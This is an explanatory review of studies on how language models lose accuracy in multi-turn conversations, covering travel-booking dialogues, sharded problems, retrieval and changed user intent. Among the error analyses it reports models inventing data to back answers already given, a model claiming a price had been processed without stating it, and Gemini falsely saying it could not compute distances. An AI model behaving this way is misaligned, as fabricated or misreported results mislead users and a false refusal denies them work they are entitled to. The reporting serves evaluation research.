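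Removing only the tools raised the average by 8 points or more for five models, with Command A gaining the most. The other three, Qwen3 235B, Gemini and Claude, gained 2 points or less. Claude's average was unchanged, but its distance score rose by 27 points and its last-train score by 23, while its direction score fell by 28.

Shortening the prompt alone gave mixed results. For each task, the researchers removed the half of the domains that the task did not need, along with their tools. A question about trains and hotels, for example, would come without instructions on restaurants or attractions. Qwen3 4B gained 13 points and Command A gained 10, but Qwen3 30B lost 2, as its score on the last-train task fell from 0.88 to 0.45. Claude gained 6 points, nearly all of them on the distance task.

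### The assistant's role and the instruction to think

The role experiment added two sentences to the isolated problem, one telling the model that it was a helpful assistant providing travel guidance for Cambridge and the other asking for a friendly, polite and helpful tone. Qwen3 4B lost 10 points, mainly because its score on the last-train questions fell from 0.95 to 0.29. The stronger models lost less, with Claude and Qwen3 235B down 3 points and DeepSeek down less than 1. The walking-order questions had the most widespread decline, with seven of the eight models scoring lower.

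Kartáč and colleagues describe the effect of the role prompt as significant for most models in one passage and as affecting half of them in another. Two sentences about politeness and a job title should not affect arithmetic at all. They also appear to shorten the replies, which is a plausible reason for the lower accuracy, since a model writing as a polite clerk would write fewer of the steps that harder problems require. The role is still too weak to explain most of the dialogue gap. For the larger models it lowers accuracy by a few points, while adding turns to the same isolated problem lowers it by 15 or more.

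If short replies are the problem, asking the model to think might help. The researchers added an instruction to the dialogue to "take more time to think about the answer" when the question requires reasoning. Six models improved and two got worse. Qwen3 4B gained 17 points, Command A 10 and Qwen3 30B 8. Claude gained 5, but only because it improved sharply on the distance task; its combined score on the other seven did not improve. DeepSeek's score on the last-train task fell from 0.81 to 0.26.

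The instruction did not make the replies longer, which helps explain the weak result, because a model without a thinking mode can take more time only by writing more tokens. A more direct test would tell the model to write out its calculation before answering. The researchers did not run that test, so their result shows that a vague request to think is unreliable, but not how much of the lost performance an explicit request for steps would recover.

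### What went wrong in the replies

The researchers also read dialogue replies to problems that the same model had solved in isolation. They describe eight kinds of error but don't report how often each occurred, so it's unclear how much each kind contributes to the gap.

One common error is to give the answer before working it out. In one problem, six people book a hotel for two nights. Two take single rooms at £40 each a night, the other four share two double rooms at £75 each a night, and one of those four arrives a day late. The late arrival doesn't change the room price, so the bill is £160 + £300 = £460. Qwen3 30B reached this answer when given the problem on its own, after considering the late guest. In dialogue it opened with a total of £330. It then wrote a breakdown that came to £305, wrote that it would recalculate, cited a booking confirmation that did not exist and returned to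 £330.

The model stated the total before writing its breakdown, so the breakdown could only support or contradict it. Command A gave an even clearer example with another hotel. It stated a total of £1,024, then listed charges of £750, £365 and £73 as if they added up to that total, but they come to £1,188. DeepSeek and Mistral Small also often answered first.

Other replies avoid the problem. Gemini refused to calculate a distance, saying it lacked the ability, although it scores 0.98 on distance questions asked in isolation. Sometimes it first called a distance function that was not among its tools. DeepSeek asked which hotel the user was staying at, although the conversation had already established this. Qwen3 30B told one user that the system had calculated and processed the total ticket price, but never stated the price. Claude, Mistral Small and Qwen3 235B rarely gave such replies.

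Mistral Small more often took shortcuts. It nearly always said yes when asked whether one place was west of another, and its score on directions fell from 0.99 to 0.48, about chance level. Qwen3 4B concluded that a museum could not be south of a restaurant because both were in the east of the city, without using the coordinates it had. Command A listed trains at 19:27, 20:57, 22:27 and 23:57, which are 90 minutes apart, but said they ran roughly every two hours. Kartáč and colleagues name shortcuts and avoidance as the main reasons for the large gaps on the spatial tasks.

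Some models invented data, sometimes apparently to support an answer they had already given. For example, Qwen3 30B told a user that trains ran every 30 minutes when they ran every 60, then listed departures with an invented train halfway between each real one and the next.

Models also applied rules backwards. DeepSeek applied a 60% discount to a fare of £28.70 by multiplying by 0.6, which gives £17.22 instead of £11.48. In another reply, it took a larger east–west coordinate to mean further west, although the prompt placed the origin in the south-west corner of the map. Qwen3 235B made the same kind of mistake about whether a gallery was north of a restaurant. The printed example gives "yes" as the correct answer, but the coordinates put the gallery to the south. Since Qwen3 235B has a perfect score on directions in isolation, this answer-key error is probably only in the printed example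 and did not affect the scoring.

The remaining errors concern limits and conditions. One user wanted restaurants open for at least an hour between 06:30 and 09:00. Qwen3 235B loosened the condition to "at least a moment" and offered one that opened at exactly 09:00. Qwen3 30B described a 19:35 train arrival as being before a 19:01 sunset.

BOULDER's dialogue scores penalize a refusal and an inverted discount equally, but the two failures need different fixes. An assistant that says it can't measure distances, when it can, may need only a better prompt or a function that does the calculation. One that reads the coordinates and gets the direction backwards has made a reasoning error.

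### How far the result reaches

All the problems concern travel around one city, and Kartáč and colleagues say that other uses, such as medical advice, may make different demands. In all their tasks, the data arrives early and the hard question comes at the end, after some easy exchanges about preferences. A conversation that was mathematical from the start might not encourage the same short, casual replies.

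The scripted history has advantages, but it gives every tested model earlier messages as if the model had written them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 paraphrased these messages from templates, with instructions to keep them friendly and not too formal. A model that naturally writes more carefully might have set a different tone and kept to it. On the other hand, the script leaves out the bad searches and earlier mistakes that occur in real conversations. The measured gap could therefore be larger or smaller than the gap in a real booking service.

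The researchers ran several of the open models in quantised form, which saves memory by storing each parameter with fewer bits. Command A and Qwen3 235B used roughly four bits per parameter. Comparing each model with itself removes most of the effect of quantisation on the results, and the gap also appears in models that were not quantised. Quantisation could still harm performance more in a long dialogue than in a short prompt, in which case the full versions would have somewhat smaller gaps.

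Leaving out models with a thinking mode matters more. The researchers acknowledge that a separate reasoning trace is an obvious remedy, but they set it aside because a booking assistant has to answer quickly and cheaply, especially when the user is speaking to it. That reasoning fits a telephone service, where a few seconds of silence would be awkward, better than it fits a written chat. BOULDER identifies the loss of written steps in conversation as a danger, but it does not test whether this loss still affects the answers of models with a thinking mode.

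## Problems revealed piece by piece over several turns

In BOULDER's dialogues, the model has all the data when the hard question arrives, but in many real requests the user asks first and supplies the details over the next few messages. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, split problems from existing benchmarks into pieces and had a simulated user reveal them one at a time. On average, models scored 39% lower than they did on isolated problems. The revised version (2026) won one of two Outstanding Paper awards at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Kamath, Artzi and colleagues (2026), in *Announcing the ICLR 2026 Outstanding Papers*, praise its experimental design. They mention concerns that the tested models were dated, but consider the conclusions still relevant to newer ones.

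### Cutting a problem into shards

One GSM8K problem concerns Jay, who is making snowballs for a fight with his sister. He makes 20 an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and the question is how long he needs to have 60. Since eight melt each hour, he gains 12 an hour and needs five hours. Laban and colleagues divide the problem into five shards, which in substance are:

1. How long will it be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight?
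2. The fight is against his sister.
3. He makes 20 snowballs an hour.
4. He wants 60 in total.
5. Two of them melt every 15 minutes.

After the fourth shard, the correct answer is three hours. The fifth shard changes it, so a model that has already answered has to redo the calculation.

To make the shards, a language model picks out the pieces of information in a problem and rewords each one as something a user might type. The first shard always states the goal, and the others have to make sense in any order. The researchers drop problems with fewer than three pieces. They then run three versions of each remaining problem ten times each: the original, the shards joined in one message, and the shards joined in random order. A problem stays in the test only if both joined versions score at least 80% of the original's score. Finally, two of the researchers review every set of shards by hand.

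These filters favour problems with several conditions. The researchers kept only 45 of the 164 programming problems in HumanEval and discarded the rest as too simple to split.

### The simulated user

The user simulator is GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. It receives all the shards and the conversation so far, picks the shard that fits best and rephrases it. If the tested model asks how fast Jay works, for example, the simulator should reveal the third shard. Its instructions describe a lazy user in a hurry who reveals at most one shard per message and never asks questions. When the tested model asks about something outside the shards, this user says "I don't know" or similar. The tested model gets no notice that more information is coming.

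GPT-4o-mini also sorts each reply into one of seven kinds, such as a clarifying question, a refusal or an answer attempt, and extracts the answer from any attempt. A task-specific scorer then marks the answer. The conversation ends at the first correct attempt or when the user has no shards left, and it receives the score of its best attempt. Laban and colleagues manually checked simulated conversations and estimate that errors in this setup disadvantaged the tested model in fewer than 2% of them.

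### Scores on six tasks

The test covers six tasks, with 90 to 120 problems each. Four are marked right or wrong: writing a Python function, writing a database query, writing calls to a program's functions ("actions"), and solving GSM8K problems. The other two, captioning tables and summarizing about 20 documents, are scored from 0 to 100. Captions are scored on word overlap with human captions, and a language model grades the summaries for coverage and citations.

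The 15 models range from Llama 3.1 8B, which runs on a single computer, to GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest models of early 2025. Each model worked on each problem ten times in isolation, ten times with all the shards in one message and ten times in conversation. This made more than 200,000 simulated conversations and cost about $5,000. Averaging the published scores over the models gives:

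| Task | Isolated | Shards in one message | Shards over several turns | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database | 87.6 | 80.9 | 35.6 | 52.0 |
| Actions | 90.0 | 89.5 | 50.8 | 39.2 |
| Mathematics | 87.1 | 86.2 | 60.4 | 26.7 |
| Code | 72.1 | 65.6 | 50.6 | 21.4 |
| Captions | 35.5 | 35.9 | 24.2 | 11.3 |
| Summaries | 21.9 | 21.0 | 14.0 | 7.9 |

Scores were lower in conversation than in isolation for 87 of the 88 combinations of model and task. The exception is Cohere's Command A, which scored 27.7 on captions in isolation and 27.9 in conversation. Strong models did not lose a smaller share of their scores than weak ones. GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.1 8B both lost about 38%.

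Unlike BOULDER, the test includes two models with a thinking mode, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1. They lost 36% and 39% respectively, so a separate reasoning trace doesn't necessarily close the gap. Both are early models of this type, however, and Tack and colleagues have since tested 2026 models on similar tasks.

### Three summary figures

The 39% is a relative loss. For each model and task, Laban and colleagues divide the conversational score by the isolated score, then average these ratios over tasks and models. The same drop in points therefore counts for more when the isolated score is low. Claude 3 Haiku's fall from 11.6 to 1.6 on summaries counts as a loss of 86%, while GPT-4.1's fall from 93.0 to 46.0 on databases counts as 51%. The average score over all models and tasks fell by 27 points, from 67 to 40.

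A figure caption in the 2025 version gives the drop as 35%. The 2026 version gives 39% in the same place, so both numbers describe the same comparison and the later one replaces the earlier. The 35% might have come from the four right-or-wrong tasks, where the average gap is 35 points (from 84 to 49), but the match could be a coincidence.

Both introductions also describe a fall from 90% to 65%, without naming the models or tasks behind it. These figures resemble strong models' results on mathematics alone, where Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 90.2 to 64.3. They can't be averages over all six tasks, because even Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model in isolation, averages only 78 on them. A fall from 67 to 40 better summarizes the whole experiment.

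### Aptitude and unreliability

Because each model tries each problem ten times, the researchers can also measure how much its results vary. If S is the set of scores S₁ to S_N from N attempts at one problem, they define

average performance P = (S₁ + … + S_N) / N,

aptitude A = the 90th percentile of S,

unreliability U = the 90th percentile of S − the 10th percentile of S.

Each measure is then averaged over the problems. Aptitude is roughly how well the model does when a conversation goes well, and unreliability is the gap in performance between its good and bad conversations.

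In an example from Laban and colleagues, a model tries ten problems ten times each. In isolation it always solves nine of them and never solves the tenth, so its average and its aptitude are both 90 and its unreliability is 0. In conversation its average falls to 60, which could happen in several ways:

| What the model does in conversation | Average | Aptitude | Unreliability |
|---|---|---|---|
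| Solves six problems every time and four never | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Solves nine problems in six or seven attempts out of ten, and one never | 60 | 90 | 90 |
| Solves three problems every time, five in six attempts out of ten, and two never | 60 | 80 | 50 |

(The paper prints an unreliability of 60 for the last row, but only five of the ten problems vary, so the figure should be 50.)

The real results look most like the last row. Averaged over the 15 models, aptitude fell from 76 to 65 and unreliability rose from 24 to 50. The paper reports these changes as a drop of about 16% and an increase of 112%. The 10th percentile, which represents a bad conversation, fell from 53 to 15. The stronger models were more reliable in isolation but mostly lost this advantage in conversation. GPT-4.1's unreliability rose from 14 to 47, while Llama 3.1 8B's rose from 49 to 56.

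Laban and colleagues conclude that models lose a little aptitude and a great deal of reliability in conversation. Their definitions of the two measures make that result more likely. On a right-or-wrong task with ten attempts, a model that solves a problem two to eight times scores 100 for both aptitude and unreliability on that problem. If its successes drop from ten to three, aptitude stays at 100 and the whole loss counts as unreliability. The data do show that models can still solve most problems some of the time. But a user who has one conversation, with a three-in-ten chance of a right answer, has lost more than the phrase "minor loss in aptitude" suggests.

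Making the model's output less random doesn't solve the problem. Temperature controls how often a model picks a token other than the most probable one. In a smaller test on 40 problems, lowering it from 1 to 0 cut GPT-4o's unreliability in isolation from 17.8 to 2.8. In conversation, unreliability was still about 30 with both the model and the simulated user at 0. The output of commercial models varies slightly even at temperature 0, and a small difference in the first reply can change the rest of the conversation.

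### All the shards in one message

Laban and colleagues report that models kept 95.1% of their isolated scores when they received all the shards as a list in a single message. This format keeps the rewording but removes the turns. If the shards had lost an important fact, scores would have fallen here too, so most of the drop must come from spreading the information over turns.

The researchers had already removed every problem on which models did badly in a trial run with the joined shards, so the control shows only that rewording does little harm on the problems in this test.

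The drop in scores from joining the shards also varied by task: less than a point on mathematics and actions, 6.5 points on code (30% of the total gap for that task) and 6.7 points on databases (13%). Small models' scores fell most with the new wording. Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 13B and Claude 3 Haiku kept between 86% and 92% of their scores.

### Two turns are enough

Users seldom reveal one fact per message, so the researchers also varied the size of the shards. They chose 31 problems with exactly eight shards each and had a language model merge the shards into sets of seven, six and so on down to two. They then tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on every version.

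When the same information was split across two messages instead of given in one, GPT-4o's aptitude fell from 100 to 87 and its unreliability rose from 19 to 49. GPT-4o-mini's aptitude fell from 90 to 68 and its unreliability rose from 32 to 45. Laban and colleagues conclude that two turns are enough for a model to get lost, and that splitting the information into more pieces makes little further difference.

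The first conclusion fits the data better than the second. GPT-4o's aptitude hardly changed after the second shard, but its unreliability kept rising and reached 71 with eight shards. As the researchers note, a problem with eight conditions is also harder than most in the test, which have three to five shards, and omitting half of its conditions removes a lot of information. Results from two older models on 31 problems can't establish how much a short follow-up message harms an ordinary request.

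Spreading a task over several turns does not by itself cause the loss. In a seventh task, the same two models translated a German document of ten sentences, receiving two sentences per turn. Both scored at least as well in conversation as in isolation (42.1 against 41.7 for GPT-4o-mini, and 40.9 against 35.9 for GPT-4o). Each new pair of sentences adds to the translation without making the earlier part wrong, whereas a late fact in the snowball problem changes the whole answer.

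### Four behaviours that may explain the loss

Laban and colleagues searched the conversations for patterns and blame four.

Models answer too early. On code and mathematics, they scored 30.9 on average in conversations where their first attempt came in the first fifth of the turns, and 64.4 where it came in the last fifth. Since only the best attempt counts, an early wrong answer can lower the score only by influencing later replies. Part of the gap may be automatic, however, because a correct attempt ends the conversation. The researchers don't make clear whether they measured timing against the conversation's actual length, but if they did, a correct first attempt would always fall in the last fifth.

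Models also build on their earlier attempts instead of starting over. Final answers in conversation were 20% to 300% longer than answers to the same problems in isolation. Even correct programs were 27% longer, at 850 characters compared with 668. In one mathematics conversation, Llama 3.1 8B first described four pastries that had nothing to do with the problem. It kept revising details it had made up, and finally gave the calories for one kind of muffin when the user wanted the total.

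Third, models tend to neglect the middle of the conversation. In the summary task, new documents arrive at every turn. By the eighth turn, 20% of the citations went to documents from the latest turn and 13% to those from the first, but only 8% each to those from the second and third.

The last pattern is that longer replies went with lower scores. The researchers compared attempts by the same model at the same problem, so difficulty can't explain the result. Attempts with the longest fifth of replies scored 35.6 on average, compared with 40.7 for the shortest fifth. Actions were the exception, with the shortest replies scoring lowest.

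This finding and BOULDER's, that short replies went with wrong answers, can both be true. In BOULDER the model had complete data, and a short reply left out the working. When the data are incomplete for most of the conversation, a long reply has more room for guesses that the model later treats as facts. None of the four analyses changes one behaviour while holding everything else constant, so they support the explanation but don't prove it.

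### Is it still the same problem?

After the last shard, the model has all the facts that the isolated version provides. The single-message control shows that a model would lose very little accuracy if it ignored its own earlier replies and solved the problem from the user's messages.

In the isolated version, though, the user asks a complete question, while the last message in the conversation may be a remark that two snowballs melt every 15 minutes. If the model replies with a question, the conversation ends because the user has no shards left, and the model fails unless an earlier attempt was right. The paper doesn't report how many failures happened this way.

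The simulated user is also unusually passive. Laban and colleagues saw it correct the model only rarely. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) objects that such a user lets stand wrong assumptions that a real one might correct. Someone who wanted to know about muffins, for example, would probably have asked where the other pastries came from. The paper attributes the failures mainly to a mismatch between what users express and what models take them to mean, rather than to a lack of capacity or depth of reasoning.

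The scoring method may also account for some of the drop on the actions task. In one example, the user wants 20 minutes of Taylor Swift and 15 minutes of Maroon 5. An assistant that has already written the call for Taylor Swift might reasonably write only the one for Maroon 5 in the next turn, but the scoring program requires all the calls in one answer. This would help explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from 95.4 to 33.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 97.8 to 36.3, while the weaker Llama 3.3 70B fell only from 95.0 to 71.0. The paper doesn't examine this possibility.

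The scoring rule favours the conversational setting. A model gets one attempt at a problem in isolation but up to five in a conversation with five shards, and the test ends at the first correct answer, before a later message can mislead it. A lucky guess about a missing fact, or a problem remembered from training, therefore earns full credit. Because models still score lower in conversation despite this advantage, the gap is hard to dismiss as an artefact of scoring, at least on mathematics, where none of the doubts about actions apply.

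### Whether real conversations would be worse

Laban and colleagues believe their simulation most likely underestimates the problem. The simulated user states the goal in the first message and eventually supplies every fact. Real people misunderstand terms, leave things out, give up, or ask for something impossible.

These are good reasons to expect more failures in real conversations, but weaker reasons to expect a larger gap between single-message and multi-turn results, because a person who forgets a fact or wants the impossible will get a bad answer to a single message too. Real users can also put three facts in one message, reject a wrong assumption or start a new chat, which the simulated user can't do.

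People often make incomplete requests, but they don't always omit as much as the simulated user does. In an experiment that Laban and colleagues cite, hired annotators had to pass on a complete problem through a chat, and about two thirds of the time they left something out. Another study they cite found that slight omissions are as frequent as severe ones in public chat logs, whereas the simulated user always starts with a severe one. Laban and colleagues concede that revealing so little at a time is unrealistic and call their own experiment a stress test. It doesn't show whether the gap for real users is larger or smaller than 27 points.

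The size of the test sets is a smaller concern. *Found in Conversation* (2026), which reports that its training method largely closes the gap, notes that the released sets hold only about 100 problems per task. Differences of a few points between models are therefore unreliable, but gaps of 20 to 50 points are far too large to be chance.

### Rewording and turns in systems that search

Many chatbots use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program searches a collection of documents and adds the passages it finds to the model's prompt. Conversation can then cause the search to fail as well as the model. Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation*, measured both kinds of failure with 750 questions, ten models, seven search methods and 1.5 million simulated conversations.

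Each question needs several facts. One asks for the start date of the Real Housewives series set in the largest city of the state where the radio station WEKL transmits. WEKL is in Georgia, Georgia's largest city is Atlanta, and the Atlanta series began on October 7, 2008. In one conversation, Llama 3.3 70B gave the date of the New York series when it had been given only the programme's name, then gave the right date after the last shard. As in the earlier study, scoring uses the model's best attempt.

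The score is F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and rewards words shared with the correct answer while penalizing missing and superfluous ones. Handa and Azad split the total loss into two parts:

isolated − conversation = (isolated − shards in one message) + (shards in one message − conversation).

The first part is the loss from rewording and the second the loss from turns. When the search uses all the user's messages so far, the averages over the ten models and five sets of questions are as follows, with a minus sign for a gain:

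| Search method | Loss from rewording | Loss from turns | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 11.7 | −5.2 | 6.5 |
| RAPTOR | 8.1 | −2.2 | 5.8 |
| Dense search | 7.2 | −1.2 | 6.0 |
| HippoRAG2 | 7.1 | −0.3 | 6.8 |
| ToG-2 | 2.8 | 0.9 | 3.7 |
| LightRAG | 2.0 | 0.2 | 2.1 |
| HippoRAG | 1.4 | 3.4 | 4.8 |
| No search | 2.5 | 1.5 | 4.0 |

The total loss averages 5.1 points across the seven search methods, or 11.7% of the isolated score. Rewording accounts for all of it, while spreading the problem over several turns raises the score by about half a point. This is nearly the reverse of the earlier study, where rewording had little effect and the turns caused most of the loss.

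Much of the difference comes from the search. BM25 ranks passages by the words they share with the query, and a chatty list of clues contains many useless words. Its top five passages included 45.6% of the needed evidence when the query was the original question, but only 18.6% when it was the joined shards. Repeated searches over several turns find some of the evidence it missed. HippoRAG, LightRAG and ToG-2 first have a language model extract names or keywords from the query, so the new wording affects them less.

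Searching with only the latest message raises the average loss to 7.1 points. In the Real Housewives conversation, the third message mentioned only "the largest city of the state", and the search returned five irrelevant passages, including one about a temple.

The setting closest to the earlier experiment is the one without search, where the models answer from memory. There they lost 17% of their scores, compared with 39% in the earlier study, and rewording the question caused more of the loss than spreading it over several turns. Unlike in the earlier study, unreliability did not rise. It stayed at 16, with good and bad attempts declining by about the same amount. Unreliability rose only with search, from 13.4 to 19.7. However, these questions mostly test recall of linked facts, and the isolated score without search was only 23.0, so scores had less room to fall than in code or mathematics.

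Handa and Azad also compared isolated runs with conversations in pairs where both had found all the necessary passages. The conversations still scored 11.6 points lower (62.1 against 73.7), and Handa and Azad take this as evidence that models fail to combine facts from different turns. But the comparison may be uneven. According to the study's formula, the prompt at each turn contains the conversation and the passages from the latest search, but not those from earlier searches, so a model might have to combine a passage in its prompt with one that is no longer there. Conversations that reach the right answer early also stop searching early, which makes them less likely to find all the passages and be included in this comparison.

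The losses differ widely between models. GPT-5.6 Luna, the only one that reasoned in thinking mode, had the best scores in both settings and lost 5.4 points with search. Google's Gemma 4 31B lost only 0.7, falling from 44.3 to 43.6. But its unreliability nearly doubled, from 7.6 to 15.0, because its best scores were higher in conversation than in isolated answers and its worst scores were lower. The extra attempts that a conversation allows may account for some of the rise in its best scores.

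## Conversations in which requirements are clarified, changed or withdrawn

In the sharding experiment by Laban and colleagues, every user message added a fact and none took one back. Real users also ask what a detail is for, replace it, or suggest a change and then drop the idea. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested all three behaviours on the same problems in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*. Their benchmark, Intent-Eval (September 2026), adapts 414 of the sharded tasks: 103 in mathematics, 100 in code, 107 in database queries and 104 in actions (function calls).

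### One purchase, four conversations

In one of the mathematics problems, a chef buys four bags of onions. Each bag weighs 50 pounds and a pound costs $1.50, so the chef spends 4 × 50 × $1.50 = $300. In the dialogue, the user first asks how much the chef spent, then gives the number of bags, the weight and the price in separate messages. Chen and colleagues wrote four versions, which differ only in what follows the mention of four bags:

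- Original: the user goes straight on to the weight.
- Neutral: the user asks two questions about the number of bags, such as how it enters the calculation.
- Retained: the user suggests that the chef bought two bags, then withdraws the suggestion with "Ignore that revision."
- Revised: the user makes the same suggestion and then accepts it, so the correct answer becomes $150.

The simulated user then supplies the remaining facts. A language model, Qwen3.6 27B, phrases these messages, while the questions, suggestions and decisions come from fixed templates. The researchers read 2,345 of the simulated user's messages and found that 98.6% of those meant to convey part of the task did so properly.

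Each task also has four single-message controls. One is the original problem, and another states the changed problem, with two bags from the start. The other two give the original problem, add the suggestion as an afterthought, and then accept or reject it.

### What each addition costs

The main results cover eight models, from Llama 3.1 8B to Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. Averaging their published scores by domain gives these accuracies, in percent:

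| Domain | Isolated | Original dialogue | With clarification | Change accepted | Change rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 93.6 | 64.1 | 62.0 | 57.3 | 53.0 |
| Code | 86.9 | 74.8 | 62.8 | 64.8 | 65.0 |
| Database | 91.5 | 38.7 | 38.7 | 36.7 | 31.8 |
| Actions | 94.8 | 45.6 | 41.5 | 41.8 | 40.9 |
| All 414 tasks | 91.73 | 55.43 | 51.00 | 49.88 | 47.37 |

Most of the loss comes from spreading the task over several turns, which lowers accuracy by 36.30 points. Compared with that plain dialogue, two clarifying questions lower accuracy by a further 4.43 points, an accepted change by 5.55 and a rejected change by 8.06. Models solve 90.85% of the changed problems when one message states them directly, so the changes do not make the problems much harder.

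A rejected change lowers accuracy even without a conversation. When a single message contained the problem, the suggested change and its withdrawal, accuracy fell from 91.73% to 84.21%. The two smallest models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, accounted for about two thirds of the drop. The other six models lost 3.5 points on average.

The dialogues show a similar divide between models. Compared with the plain dialogue, a rejected change lowered scores by 18.6 points for Qwen3 8B and 9.2 for GPT-5.6 Luna, but by only 2.9 for Claude Sonnet 5 and 2.2 for DeepSeek V4 Flash. Sonnet 5 solved slightly more tasks after an accepted change than with no change (257 against 253). The average drop of 8.06 points therefore overstates the effect of a rejected change on the better models.

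The drop in scores from clarification is just as uneven. About two thirds of it comes from code, where three models lost between 22 and 31 points. Sonnet 5 fell from 88% to 58% after two questions about the name of the function it had to write, but stayed at 88% when the user changed the name. If the questions lowered the score by making the requirement unclear, changing the name should have lowered it at least as much. The questions may instead have changed the form of the last reply, for instance if the model discussed the program without printing it again. Chen and colleagues did not test this explanation.

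### Mentioned or in effect

Chen and colleagues suggest that models treat whatever the conversation has mentioned as still in effect. To check this, they examined replies from ten models (the eight above and two smaller ones) on tasks that a model solved in the plain dialogue but failed after a decision to accept or reject a change. The rejected content appeared in 446 of 748 failed replies (59.6%) after a rejection, and the replaced content appeared in 201 of 649 (31.0%) after an acceptance.

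In one conversation with GPT-5.6 Luna, Jairus earns $0.80 per task and Jenny earns $0.50, and each completes 20 tasks. The user suggested $0.90 for Jairus, then said the revision did not work. Luna used $0.90 anyway and reported a difference of $8 instead of $6. Sonnet 5 made the opposite mistake in a problem about a $2,400 paycheck, half of which goes into retirement savings. The user raised the share spent on a car payment from 20% to 21%, but Sonnet 5 kept the 20% and reported that $720 remained instead of $696.

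Such examples show that the confusion happens, but the percentages are weaker evidence of how often it causes an error. The automatic search covers the whole reply, including explanations and code comments, so it also counts replies that mention the rejected value only to dismiss it. The paper doesn't report how often correct replies mention the rejected value.

Some of the 748 failures are also probably ordinary variation between attempts. Across the ten models, the published scores amount to 2,193 correct replies in the plain dialogue and 1,790 after a rejected change, a net loss of 403. Since 748 replies got worse, another 345 must have changed from wrong to right. The net loss is fairly close to the 446 failures that contain rejected content. For accepted changes, the net loss is 207, and 201 failures contain the replaced content. These figures would be consistent with the confusion causing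 most of the net loss and the remaining changes being noise, but the match could be a coincidence.

In a memory test in *Unable to Forget (2025)*, models had to report the latest of several values for the same item. As the number of updates grew, their wrong answers shifted from recent values to much older ones, and eventually to values that had never appeared. *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last (2026)* found that earlier values interfered with later ones more than the reverse in all 39 models tested. The models showed no sign of uncertainty in more than 97% of the wrong retrievals.

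Holding on to an old value could explain Sonnet 5's mistake about the car payment, but not why rejected changes lowered performance more than accepted ones in Intent-Eval. After a rejection, the newest number in the conversation is wrong, and the user doesn't repeat the right one. The model has to work out what "that revision" refers to and return to the earlier value. Rejections might lower performance much less if the user restated that value, as in "so it's still four bags".

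Longer conversations made matters worse. In tests with up to four rounds of clarification or rejection, each adding two user messages, four of the smaller models had these average accuracies:

| Added rounds | Clarification | Rejected changes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.6% | 47.6% |
| 1 | 44.0% | 32.2% |
| 2 | 41.5% | 27.1% |
| 3 | 40.1% | 25.9% |
| 4 | 39.5% | 26.8% |

Nearly three quarters of the accuracy loss from rejected changes occurred in the first round, and accuracy fell little further after the second. Four rounds of further clarification after the user's decision also lowered accuracy, by 2.7 points when the user had rejected the change and by 3.5 points when the user had accepted it.

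### Dialogues built backwards

The second study, *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack and colleagues, July 2026), built conversations backward from benchmark problems. The researchers had GPT 5.1 separate a problem's question from its conditions, made the complete problem the user's final request, and then invented the earlier part of the conversation. Because the dialogue ends on the original problem, the original answer key still applies.

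One database problem asks how many female customers born before 1950 opened accounts in the Sokolov district. In an invented conversation leading up to this question, the user might switch to a new task by asking for a list of customers and then for the count, revise a condition by correcting a wrong year to 1950, or reveal a condition by mentioning the district late. The study's main test uses each of these three kinds of change twice, for six changes over seven turns.

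GPT 5.1 also checked the material. It had to get the same answer from the extracted question and conditions as from the original problem, and facts invented for an earlier task were not allowed to change the final answer. Templates turned most of the changes into messages, with openings such as "Wait, I need to correct that", and reproduced every number exactly.

The four datasets were GSM8K (200 problems), BIRD-SQL for database queries (100), BrowseComp+ for research questions that require searching (100), and SWE-Bench Verified for repairs to real software (50). Each cell gives accuracy in isolation and then in dialogue, in percent:

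| Model | GSM8K | BIRD-SQL | BrowseComp+ | SWE-Bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.1 | 98 → 82 | 72 → 66 | 49 → 34 | 72 → 0 |
| GPT 5.2 | 99 → 83 | 77 → 61 | 53 → 50 | 80 → 62 |
| GPT 5.5 | 99 → 80.5 | 80 → 71 | 65 → 57 | 86 → 80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98 → 82 | 75 → 72 | 51 → 40 | 86 → 84 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 96.5 → 78.5 | 76 → 53 | 36 → 15 | 76 → 76 |
| Grok 4.20 | 97.5 → 79.5 | 75 → 67 | 50 → 33 | 84 → 0 |
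| Kimi K2.5 | 97 → 75.5 | 72 → 66 | 44 → 30 | 82 → 70 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 96.5 → 79.5 | 75 → 68 | 55 → 52 | 86 → 72 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 95.5 → 73.5 | 61 → 56 | 17 → 5 | 56 → 0 |

The GSM8K result is the most reliable, because it has the largest sample and every model lost between 16 and 22 points. On SWE-Bench Verified, each problem accounts for two points, so GPT 5.5's fall from 86% to 80% is a net loss of three repairs, and Gemini's fall is a net loss of one.

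A model can score zero because it runs out of tool calls, so the three zeros don't show that GPT 5.1, Grok 4.20 and Mistral Large 3 lost the ability to repair software. Tack and colleagues allowed 100 tool calls per turn and report that several models, including GPT 5.1, used them all and timed out. Fewer than four calls in 100 ran or edited code, and the rest searched or read files. DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.6 got 200 calls per turn because they hit the limit more readily, and DeepSeek's score did not drop. A user whose assistant runs out of calls still gets no repair, but a zero reached this way reflects the call limit as well as the model's ability. The average gap for the other six models is about 9 points.

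### Which changes do the damage

Switching tasks lowered accuracy on GSM8K more than the other kinds of change did when each was tested alone. GPT 5.5 scored 99% in isolation, 96% when the user revealed conditions late, 97% when the user revised them and 87.5% when the user switched tasks. Extra turns alone did not lower accuracy. When the researchers lengthened dialogues with GPT 5.1 from four turns to seven by repeating earlier messages, accuracy went from 87.0% to 87.5%. It fell to 82.0% when the seven turns included more changes.

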